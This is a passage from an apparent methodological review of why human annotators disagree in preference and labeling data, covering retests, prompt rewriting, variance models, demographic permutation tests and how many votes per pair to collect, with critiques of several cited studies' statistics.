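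Defining the criterion in great detail is riskier. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers wrote strict rules for classifying violence on television. Their annotators agreed closely, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Higher agreement under stricter rules therefore doesn't prove that the annotators had been confused before, because the rules may have stopped them from using their own judgment.

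### Reasons that researchers identify afterwards

The best-known evidence on why people disagree in preference data is Zhang and colleagues' list of ten causes. They drew it up from 100 of the diverging pairs described earlier in each dataset. Such pairs make up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then used the list to code 50 new diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes.

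| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Error in a response | 14% | 24% |

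The three coders agreed with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partly overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors".

The coding does not support a conclusion that strong. The coders already knew the annotators had disagreed when they looked for features that might explain it. In the necklace example, one response is nearly seven times as long as the other, but that would be true even if all four annotators had agreed. Chatbot responses often differ in length or layout, so a coder can usually find something that people might disagree about. Agreement between coders does not solve this, because all three could correctly see that one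 response is longer even if length had no effect on the votes.

A comparison with pairs on which annotators agreed would help, especially if the coders did not know how anyone had voted. If 38 percent of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, the same rate in the disputed MultiPref pairs would be no evidence that length divides people. If only 10 percent did, the evidence would be strong. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison. If every vote were a coin flip between the two responses, with four votes per pair, seven eighths of the pairs would show disagreement, and coders could still find plausible causes for many of them.

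Zhang and colleagues do not report asking the annotators again either. Annotators could disagree because of length without having lasting tastes about it, so the list of causes is compatible with the earlier estimate that wavering accounts for at least half of the disagreement.

The list also has no category for misclicks or hasty reading, so it cannot show that annotators rarely make mistakes. Its "errors" are errors in the responses, which contributed to 24 percent of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs. An annotator who overlooks a false statement in a response has also made a mistake. About a fifth of the pairs in each dataset have underspecified prompts, which are ambiguous and need not involve differences of taste.

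The frequencies also depend on the prompts. Disagreements over pairs of refusals made up 20 percent of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to test harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can predict the disputed pairs, and these experiments are better evidence than the coding that the disagreements are not pure chance.

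### Rewriting ambiguous items

Changing the suspected cause of a disagreement and collecting new votes tests that cause more directly than naming it afterwards. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this for ambiguous sentences in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. In one example, nine crowdworkers read "John and Anna are married" and judged the statement "John and Anna are not a couple". Five said the first sentence left the question open, and four said it contradicted the statement. When the first sentence was reworded to specify that the two were married to each other, all nine chose contradiction. When it was reworded to specify only that both were married, seven said the question was open and two said the statement followed.

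Across all the ambiguous examples, kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after rewriting. The crowdworkers also judged which meanings were possible, and on average 93.7 percent of them accepted every intended meaning of a sentence. Most people could therefore see both meanings but had to pick a single label, so the original split didn't come from two groups who each saw only one meaning.

Linguists had chosen these examples for their ambiguity, so the experiment does not show how much ambiguity contributes to disagreement in ordinary data. But the method would also work for preference pairs. A researcher could change the database prompt to ask only for the text a server would display, and collect new votes on the same two responses. If people split as before, the prompt's ambiguity probably did not cause the disagreement.

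In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured each annotator's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between annotators, and tried a different remedy for each. Annotators rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, adding context reduced uncertainty by 21.4 percent for word pairs and 25.7 percent for comments. Among the most disputed tenth, guidelines written after annotators had discussed their differences reduced disagreement by 22.2 percent for word pairs and 11.2 percent for comments. Extreme measurements tend to move towards the average when repeated, so some of these reductions might have occurred anyway.

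When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, disagreement rose slightly, by 2.1 percent for words and 3.5 percent for comments. Perhaps some people had given middling answers because they lacked information, and took opposite sides once they had it. If so, removing ambiguity can reveal differences of opinion as well as resolve them.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked four people to judge whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither, for 500 items from ChaosNLI. The annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence explaining each choice, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the explanations for an item, including their own, without names. A label counts as an error if none of the people who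 chose it still approved of their own explanation.

The annotators did not approve 221 of their own explanations, or 11 percent. Counting each label once per item gives 878 labels, of which 129 were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 items, but 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items. The 188 is probably the number of items with at least one explanation that its writer did not approve.

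Most of the variation remained after the review. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so about a third of the labels beyond the first disappeared. Even when a label needed an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators approved, the average was 1.28. Annotators often accepted reasons for more than one answer to the same item, which suggests ambiguity more than firmly opposed views.

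The least popular labels were often valid too. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 least-chosen labels were errors. That is better than the 15 expected by chance, but deleting those labels to clean the data would have removed more valid labels than mistakes. Ranking the labels by how many of the other annotators approved them worked better, with 47 errors among the 100 most suspicious labels.

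The method identifies reasons that people no longer accept, which are not always mistakes. For the newspaper item, another annotator chose "contradiction" because the text mentions 5 or 6 cents, not $5. This annotator later rejected that explanation, although two of the others approved it. Reading a colleague's better argument could have changed the annotator's mind. The method also does not count a false belief as an error if the person still holds it a month later. The share of errors may be different in ordinary data, because ChaosNLI consists of items chosen because earlier annotators disagreed on them.

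### Dividing the variation between items and people

Chew and colleagues fitted statistical models to these data to estimate how much of the variation comes from the items, the annotators and the occasion. Their basic model gives annotator i a tendency to label item j correctly on occasion t:

tendency = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label, β_j its difficulty, ρ_i the annotator's lasting habits, and σ_ijt passing influences such as tiredness. Chew and colleagues allow for legitimate differences in interpretation by replacing μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the annotator's own lasting reading of that item.

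They first treated the label with the most approvals as correct and modelled the log-odds that an annotator would choose another one. The variance was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between occasions. The two "occasions" are two ways of scoring the same label, so the last figure does not measure whether annotators change their minds. The first way counts any label that differs from the consensus as an error. The second also considers whether the annotator later approved the explanation, and does not count a differing label as an error if the annotator rejected its explanation.

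In a second model, a label counted as an error if the annotator later rejected their own explanation for it. The variance was now 1.41 between annotators and almost zero between items. A typical annotator rejects an estimated 7 percent of their own explanations, while annotators one standard deviation below and above reject about 2 and 21 percent. Chew and colleagues infer that disagreement mainly reflects stable tendencies of annotators. However, someone who was careless in the first round or strict in the second would also reject many explanations, even if their interpretations were not unusual.

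Their most informative test models the log-odds that one person, the judge, approves a label and explanation written by another, the labeler:

log-odds of approval = α + labeler + judge + item + labeler-judge pair

The last term captures whether some judges are especially likely to approve the work of particular labelers.

| Source | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | Some people approve more explanations than others |
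| Item | 0.94 | Some items attract explanations that are harder to accept |
| Labeler-judge pair | 0.23 | Some people approve one another's work unusually often or rarely |
| Labeler | 0.02 | Some people write more acceptable explanations |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single shared truth. Their formal criterion requires the labeler and pair variances to far exceed the item variance, but together they total 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance. The largest variance is in how strict the judges were. A typical judge approved about 91 percent of explanations, while a judge one standard deviation stricter would approve about 76 percent and one equally more lenient about 97 percent. This difference in strictness may be lasting, but it does not show that the judges interpret the items differently.

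The pair variance is better evidence of shared interpretations, but in 4 of the 16 labeler-judge pairs, the labeler and judge are the same person. If people tended to favour their own explanations, that alone would increase the pair variance. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two annotators may approve each other's work because they use the same shortcut, had the same training or share expertise.

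*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reanalyses the same dataset and finds further evidence of lasting habits. One annotator chose "neutral" most often and "entailment" least often, while another chose "contradiction" most often. Such habits could come from a stricter idea of what it means for one statement to follow from another, which would be a difference in how annotators read the criterion.

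Four people are too few to measure how much annotators in general differ. Even if each person's tendency were measured perfectly and tendencies were normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. The amount of variation that comes from items rather than people may also be quite different in preference data, because the question of whether one statement follows from another has a right answer more often than the question of which of two poems is better.

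### The same pairs in a different format

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses in two formats at different times. In one format, the students scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they either chose the better response and said whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither. The same two students judged each pair in both formats, so differences between the formats cannot come from having different judges.

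Students agreed about equally often in the two formats. Two students named the same winner, or both named neither, 59 percent of the time when choosing directly and 54 percent when the winner came from their separate scores. But the items they disputed were mostly different. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item disputed if two students' answers were at least three points apart. About 10 percent of items met this threshold in the scoring format and 13 percent in the choice format. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25, where identical sets would give 1 and unrelated sets about 0.11. The sizes of the disagreements in the two formats had a correlation of 0.2.

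Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item, but they did not repeat either format, so some of the change could come from students judging inconsistently. If two fifths of items had a one-in-four chance of being disputed each time the students judged them, and the rest had none, 10 percent would be disputed each time. Only a quarter of those would be disputed again, an overlap of 0.25, even if the format made no difference. The measures of disagreement also differ, since a lenient student and a strict one can score the same response three points apart and still agree on which response is better.

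The results are still hard to explain if students had firm tastes. A student gave the same verdict in both formats 60 percent of the time, barely more often than two different students agreed when choosing directly. The criterion was "quality," which the instructions didn't define, so students may also have interpreted it differently in each format.

The study's other comparison, between different annotators, is weaker evidence about human disagreement because the new annotators were language models. Fewer than 7 percent of the disputed items were disputed among both people and models. This is a reason not to use disagreement between small language models to find pairs that divide people, but it doesn't show whether another group of people would dispute the same pairs.

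### Which causes each method can detect

| Method | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again | Wavering and momentary slips | Why lasting differences exist |
| Have researchers name reasons afterwards | Features that might divide people | Whether those features affected the votes |
| Have annotators review their own reasons | Mistakes they recognise | Mistakes they repeat, and changes of mind |
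| Rewrite the prompt | Ambiguity | Why people disagree about the clearer version |
| Define the criterion or ask about separate qualities | Differently read criteria | Whether a reading reflects a taste |
| Divide variance between items and annotators | Whether differences follow items or people | Whether people differ in strictness, reading or taste |
| Change the format | Votes that depend on how the question is asked | Whether wavering caused the change |

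None of these methods detects a difference of taste by itself. Researchers have to rule out the other causes and then look for positive evidence, such as a preference that predicts what the same person chooses elsewhere. In the necklace example, the dissenting annotator might choose the short response again a week later, still choose it when asked which reply they would rather receive, and prefer short answers to other prompts. Researchers could then reasonably say that this person likes short answers.

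## Whether disagreement follows groups of people

The person who prefers the short response in the necklace example may share that taste with others of the same age or country. If older annotators choose the longer response more often than younger ones across hundreds of pairs, with different people judging each pair, sampling noise is a poor explanation. Noise would make older annotators choose the longer response more often than younger ones on some pairs and less often on others, so these differences would mostly cancel, while a real difference in taste would remain.

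Finding no such pattern is much weaker evidence, because stable preferences for long or short responses might be equally common at every age. Older and younger annotators would then split their votes in the same proportions, even though all of the disagreement was stable.

### A permutation test with eight annotators

Suppose four older and four younger annotators judge the same ten pairs, each with a long and a short response.

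| Group | Long responses chosen, out of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 10, 9, 7, 2 | 7 |
| Younger | 8, 3, 1, 0 | 3 |

The gap between the averages is 4. A researcher can test how easily chance could produce it by keeping each annotator's votes unchanged, randomly relabeling four of the eight people as "older", and calculating the gap again. There are only 70 ways to choose four people from eight, so the researcher can try them all. If age has nothing to do with the votes, all 70 arrangements are equally likely. In 14 of them, the gap is at least 4 in either direction. The p-value is the share of arrangements with a gap at least as large as the real one, which here is 20 percent. This is weak evidence of an age difference. With more annotators, the researcher would use several thousand random shuffles instead of trying every arrangement.

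The annotators in this example differ consistently, so their votes are clearly not coin flips. One annotator chose the long response every time, which someone flipping a coin would do once in 1,024 attempts, and another never chose it. However, there is no good evidence that the difference is related to age.

The average gap can also miss real differences. If older people favor long answers to medical questions but short answers to requests for jokes, the two effects may cancel in the average. A researcher can avoid this by squaring the gap between the groups on each pair and adding up the squares. Chance alone makes this total positive, but the shuffles show how large a total chance would produce.

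### Shuffling people, not votes

Shuffling the 80 votes individually would greatly overstate the evidence for an age difference, because it treats ten votes by one person as if they came from ten people. The older annotators chose the long response in 28 of 40 votes and the younger ones in 12 of 40, and only about one such shuffle in 1,400 would produce a gap that large. But someone who loves long answers contributes ten similar votes, and that person's age may be a coincidence.

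In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed 262 people's 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are. Using a model that treated each person's ratings as independent, they found 14 significant effects of gender, race, age and education. None remained significant after they accounted for each annotator's tendency to rate high or low. The estimated effects barely changed, but their standard errors grew about 3.5 times. For estimating differences between groups, the 13,036 ratings gave only about as much information as 1,000 ratings from different people.

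Testing many groups also makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tests 20 unrelated groupings at the 5 percent level and none of them matters, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. Holm's correction guards against this by requiring the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. Researchers can also check a result by repeating the analysis on new annotators. Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 annotators of a toxicity dataset into two similar halves, and only about half of the effects appeared in both.

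Many of the effects in their study depended on both the reader's group and the text. In the Reddit data, for example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's, although age had no clear effect on its own.

### Polarization that no grouping seems to explain

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, look for group differences with a measure of polarization called nDFU. It uses the histogram of an item's ratings. Moving away from the tallest bar in either direction, the other bars should only get shorter if opinion has a single peak. The measure is

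nDFU = largest rise between neighbouring bars, moving away from the tallest / height of the tallest bar

If three people answer 1 on a five-point scale and two answer 5, the bars are 3, 0, 0, 0 and 2, and nDFU is 2/3. A histogram with a single peak gives 0. Votes between two responses always give 0 because two bars cannot form two separate peaks. The measure can therefore be used with graded preferences, but not with ordinary soft labels.

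The researchers applied it to four datasets about toxic or unsafe text: Kumar, Sap, DICES-350 and DICES-990. Kumar and Sap mostly have five or six ratings per comment. The researchers define an item's "inherent" polarization as the lowest nDFU in any subset of at least three of its annotators. If even that subset scores above zero, they conclude that no grouping of those annotators can explain the polarization. They found inherent polarization in Kumar and Sap but none in DICES. They suggest that small panels may lack members of the group that would explain the split, and that DICES is less polarized overall.

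The number of votes is a simpler explanation. Three people who gave the same answer always have an nDFU of 0. On a five-point scale, at least three of any eleven annotators must choose the same answer, so inherent polarization is zero whatever they think. DICES raters answer yes, no or unsure, so five votes are enough to guarantee zero. Either three people agree, or each answer appears at least once, and one person per answer gives a flat histogram, which also has an nDFU of 0. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found zero in samples of 5 to 50 DICES raters, but any sample of that size must give zero.

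A zero does not show that real groups explain the disagreement either. The definition counts any three people whose votes happen to match as a "group", and almost any large panel contains such a group.

With five votes on a five-point scale, the definition gives a positive score only when two of the answers 1, 3 and 5 get two votes each and the third gets one. Random answers would split this way about 3 percent of the time. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos nevertheless describe inherent polarization as common in the datasets with few votes. Perhaps their calculation divided all of an item's annotators into groups of at least three, which is impossible with five people. Either way, the unexplained part is an effect of small samples, not evidence of disagreement that groups cannot explain.

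### Race, gender and the 20-annotator estimate

To attribute polarization to real groups, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compare the average nDFU within a group with the average in random groups of the same size:

apunim = (polarization within the group − polarization within random groups) / (1 − polarization within random groups)

A group that agrees internally but disagrees with everyone else should have a negative score. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos instead interpret positive scores as disagreement with other groups and negative scores as division within the group, so it is unclear what the signs in their results mean.

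| Group | Kumar | Sap | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters | 0.207* | Not reported | −0.043* | 0.091* |
| Men | 0.042 | 0.091* | −0.019 | 0.028* |
| Women | −0.037 | −0.244* | 0.022 | −0.025* |

Asterisks mark results with a reported p-value below 0.05. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that race and gender are consistent causes of polarization. However, gender is significant in only two of the four datasets, and the sign of the score for Black raters differs between the two DICES datasets. The largest score, 0.53 for transgender raters in Kumar, is based on 31 ratings.

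The p-values are also doubtful. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found a true permutation test too slow, so they used a t-test to compare the real score with the average of 100 scores from random splits. As described, a score would be significant under this test if it lay at least a fifth of a standard deviation from that average, and about 84 percent of scores produced by chance do. Fewer than ten of the 56 groups in Kumar were significant, so the software may not match the description.

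The random splits also shuffle votes instead of people. apunim's *Module Documentation* lists ratings, group labels and comment identifiers as inputs, but no annotator identifiers. In DICES-350, the 9,077 ratings by Black raters appear to come from only 29 people. The analysis also seems to include the 19 raters whom the dataset's makers removed.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 annotators per item are enough. They repeatedly drew panels of different sizes and found that polarization estimates became steadier as panels grew, but improved little beyond 20 people. Only the DICES datasets have enough raters to test larger panels, so this number may not apply to other tasks. It also concerns averages over many items. If ten men and ten women judge a single pair and each group is evenly divided, the difference between the groups' soft labels has a margin of error of 44 percentage points.

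### Preferences within and between five countries

Large national samples greatly reduce this kind of noise. For the Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel tips, and chose among four responses. About 1,000 people per country judged each prompt, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with 49 points for four votes.

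One of the four responses was a language model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three to represent both ends and the middle of a value dimension. For 70 percent of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

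Each person received a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension, based on the responses they chose. The scores had a similar distribution in every country, clustering around the middle but with many people in each of the four combinations of values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these dimensions explain little of the variation between countries but that preferences vary widely within each one. They suggest that the prompts were too ordinary to divide countries, unlike the World Values Survey's questions about subjects such as God and abortion.

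The spread of individual scores is weaker evidence of differing values than the sample of 15,000 suggests. Zhang and colleagues left choices of the default response out of these scores, and Americans picked that response 61 percent of the time. If the prompts were divided roughly evenly between the two dimensions, a typical American's score on each is based on about three choices. Even if everyone chose among the other three responses at random, about 14 percent of people would fall into each of the four combinations. The survey can show that a population is divided on a prompt, but the individual scores exaggerate how much people's lasting values differ.

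Countries did differ in how often people chose the default response. It received 61 percent of choices in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. Even if each person's 20 choices counted as only one, the 26-point gap between the United States and India would have a margin of error below 3 points. Differences in values could be the cause, but so could translation or a preference for a certain writing style.

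Zhang and colleagues also found that people who provide ordinary preference data may never see the responses that would divide them. They tested 21 language models, whose English answers expressed almost exclusively secular-rational and self-expression values and matched only 41 percent of people's scores. When they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional response and 30 percent a survival-oriented one. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent. Two groups may therefore vote alike on four similar answers and still have different values.

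The Community Alignment dataset uses this more varied sampling. It is well suited to a permutation test that shuffles whole annotators, because its annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each and many judged the same prompts.

### How much variation demographics explain

Researchers often summarise group differences as the share of variance that they explain. For two groups of equal size, in which fractions p₁ and p₂ choose response A, the share on one pair is

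share = (p₁ − p₂)² / [4p*(1 − p*)]

If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other choose A, group membership explains only 4 percent of the variance in votes, even though the two groups' majorities choose differently.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that demographics account for 8 percent of the variance in judgments of whether tweets are sexist. That figure appears to be a mistake. The paper's model estimates variances of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language, and a logistic model of this kind has a fixed residual variance of 3.29. The first three make up 92.3 percent of the total, which is exactly the share the paper attributes to tweets. The remaining 8 percent is the residual and contains no demographic effects.

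In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, political ideology had a stronger association with one label. It explained about 7 percent of the variance in whether people labelled a post as speculation. But the roughly 3,000 judgments seem to come from only 34 workers, so a few workers' habits could account for much of this association.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses on five qualities. Their analysis allowed for each person's general tendency to rate high or low. Men rated responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Gender, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on ratings of helpfulness. People within each group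 still disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men.

Demographics explain much more when researchers average many answers from each person. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used a European survey of 50,116 people to score how closely each person's answers to several dozen questions about values and opinions matched those of ten language models. Country and 15 demographic variables together explained 28 to 43 percent of the variance in these scores, depending on the model.

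Averaging has this effect because it removes much of the variation that is specific to one question or occasion. Suppose demographics explain 2 percent of the variance in a single answer, other lasting differences between people explain 3 percent, and the remaining 95 percent is independent across answers. In an average of 40 answers, the independent part shrinks to a fortieth of its size, so the demographic share rises to 27 percent even though the differences between groups are no larger than before.

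How much country explains also depends on the questions. Wightman and colleagues found that country alone explained about as much as all 15 demographic variables together on the full set of questions. For most of the language models, its share was much smaller on 21 questions about abstract personal values. Country may matter more for opinions on current issues, which would fit the small differences between countries on everyday prompts in the Community Alignment survey.

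The disagreement that demographics don't explain is therefore partly noise, from wavering and mistakes, and partly differences in taste within every group. The retests described earlier suggest that half to four fifths of the disagreement over chatbot responses comes from people who would answer differently if asked again. If so, lasting characteristics could explain at most 20 to 50 percent of the variance in single votes, and a demographic share of 4 percent would be 8 to 20 percent of that stable part.

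A small share does mean that demographics are a poor guide to what an individual wants. In the example where the two groups split 60/40 and 40/60, knowing a person's group raises the chance of guessing their choice correctly from 50 to only 60 percent.

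## How many annotators to recruit and how to allocate them

The number of votes needed on each preference pair depends on the question. One vote on each of many pairs is enough to find out which of two chatbots people prefer, but estimating how people split on a single pair takes about 96 votes for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. The table gives rough figures for five purposes, calculated on the assumption that the population splits in a dataset range evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Under that assumption, two people agree on two thirds of the pairs.

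| Purpose | Votes per pair | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank two models | 1 | As many pairs as possible |
| Estimate average disagreement | 4 or 5 | Thousands of pairs |
| Find contested pairs | 20 to 40 | Accepting 10 to 14 percent errors |
| Describe one pair's split to within 10 points | 96 | A random sample of people |
| Separate stable disagreement from within-person variation | 2 by the same person | At least 600 repeated judgments |

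To see why one vote is enough for ranking, suppose that one chatbot wrote response A in every pair, and the researcher wants to know its average share of the votes. With N pairs and K votes on each, the variance of the estimate is

Var(p*) / N + [average of p*(1 − p*)] / (N · K)

Adding pairs shrinks both terms, but adding votes per pair shrinks only the second. If the total number of votes, N · K, is fixed, one vote per pair is best.

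Estimating average disagreement requires at least two votes per pair. Four are better because they allow six comparisons between voters instead of one. Beyond five, the extra comparisons don't make up for labeling fewer pairs. Identifying which pairs are contested is harder. With the earlier threshold of a one-fifth minority, 26 percent of pairs are misclassified with four votes each, 14 percent with 20 and 10 percent with 40. Errors fall slowly because some pairs always lie close to the threshold.

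Estimating the within-person share of disagreement to within 10 points takes about 600 independent repeat judgments if people make the same choice again 77 percent of the time, as in the earlier estimate. If each person gives ten repeat judgments and these are correlated at 0.1, the total rises to nearly 1,200.

### Training a model on 3 to 100 votes per item

A model that learns to predict how annotators split may need fewer votes per item, because noise in individual labels partly averages out over the training set. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this on 3,113 ChaosNLI items, each with three possible labels and 100 votes. Kohli trained a small language model on 2,179 of them, using soft labels made from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 votes per item, and tested it on 467 others.

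One measure was the match between the predicted distribution and the human one, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ h · log(h / p)

Here h is the fraction of people who chose a label, p is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the three labels. The other measure was the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the human votes, which is high if the model's probabilities are most spread out on the items that people disagree about most. The table gives the improvement over a model trained on majority labels, as a percentage of the improvement with 100 votes.

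| Votes per item | Match to the human distribution | Identifying disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The match levels off at about 10 votes per item, while identifying disputed items takes 20 to 50. Kohli explains that the match depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes are enough to estimate well, whereas entropy also depends on the smaller shares. Sampling noise in the labels is part of the reason entropy needs more votes. Entropies calculated from 3 votes had a correlation of 0.44 with those from 100 votes, and 20 votes raised it to 0.85. Even when the model was trained on all 100 votes, its entropies had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, so it still missed much of how disagreement varies between items.

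Soft labels might help only because they stop a model from being too confident. Label smoothing does that without any extra votes, by moving a fixed share α of the target from the majority label to all three labels equally:

target = (1 − α) · majority label + α/3

With α = 0.3, every item gets a target of 80 percent for the majority label and 10 percent for each of the others. Kohli tried five values of α. The best reduced the divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, more than halfway to the 0.136 achieved with soft labels. But smoothing did not help the model learn which items people dispute, apparently because that requires real votes. The entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.49 for majority labels and 0.64 for soft labels.

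Kohli also trained the model on the votes of 80 annotators and tested it against the other 20. The correlation was 0.58 with soft labels and 0.42 with the best smoothing. Sampling noise in one group's votes could not predict how another group would vote on different items, so the soft labels must have recorded some real differences between items. The test cannot distinguish items where people firmly disagree from items where each person wavers.

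These thresholds may not apply to preferences. "Contradiction" means the same thing for every item, but "response A" is a different text each time, so a model has to learn which features of long responses divide people. Kohli's main model had also already learned the inference task from other data. With only two options, the share of the more popular response determines the entropy, so Kohli's explanation about smaller shares no longer applies. The gap between the two measures still appeared on DICES-990, where Kohli reduced the safety ratings to two classes. Three votes achieved 90 percent of the improvement in the match and 62 percent of the improvement in identifying disputed items. Kohli calls this check exploratory because the two datasets differ in six ways, including the task and the balance of the labels.

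A team that could afford only a few votes per item might also do worse than the table suggests, because Kohli reduced the votes only on the training items and always used 100 votes each on another 467 items to decide when to stop training.

### More pairs or more votes per pair

Kohli kept the same items throughout, so going from 3 votes per item to 100 multiplied the cost by about 33. A team with a fixed budget has to label fewer pairs to get more votes on each.

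Two 2024 studies of ranking supported rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations. They simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and checked how often a second study preserved every significant difference found in the first. Studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per item on half as many documents. Assigning all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater also improved stability, roughly doubling it for English to German. The raters were experts, and no item had more than three ratings.

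Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, proved a similar result for comparing two classifiers by how often they match the majority view. The classifiers could be two reward models that each predict which response most people prefer. If one vote matches the majority view with probability q, the better classifier's expected lead on the test is proportional to 2q − 1. Taking the majority of three votes multiplies that lead by

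1 + 2q(1 − q)

which is 1.42 when q is 0.7 and can never exceed 1.5. Spending the same three votes on three different items improves precision by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so single votes win. The proof covers large budgets, and a numerical search of nearly five billion settings gave the same answer for small ones. The result can fail if new items are expensive, or if errors in the votes systematically favour the worse classifier. New preference pairs are usually cheap, because a language model can write the responses.

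Other studies recommend many more votes per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated human ratings and two models, one that answered exactly as people do and one with slightly distorted answers. They measured each model's mean absolute error, the average gap between its mean rating of an item and the human mean. By this measure, extra votes per item helped more than extra items, and a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human ratings, extra items helped more. A small change in an item's ratings always changes the size of the error but seldom changes which model is closer.

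*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to labels without a numerical scale. For each of five datasets, 1,000 judgments or fewer were enough to tell the two models apart on at least one measure, and the designs that needed the fewest judgments almost always had more than 10 votes per item.

Both sets of simulations treated the votes on different items as independent, although one person usually judges many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) compared this assumption with keeping the same raters across all items. For DICES-350, keeping the same raters raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 under mean absolute error. When the same people judge every conversation, averaging out their individual habits requires more people rather than more conversations.

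The study tested no more than 100 raters per item, and above 20 it tested only multiples of 20, so 100 is not a precise optimum. It found this figure with a total of 1,000 judgments, so 100 raters per conversation left only ten conversations. Making the worse model less distorted raised the best number only from 80 to 100. With accuracy as the metric and the original distortion, the best number stayed at 40. The result is better evidence for recruiting more people than for collecting 100 votes on every item. A team can also bring in more people by having different annotators judge different pairs.

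The recommendations differ mainly because they rely on different measures of model performance. Suppose 70 percent of the population prefers response A in a pair, one model correctly predicts 70 percent, and another predicts 100 percent. Measured against a single vote, the correct model has an average absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so it looks worse than the overconfident model, whose average error is 0.30. With 40 votes, the correct model's error falls to about 0.06 and the other's stays at 0.30. Absolute error therefore needs many votes per pair, while counting how often a model picks the majority's favourite does not.

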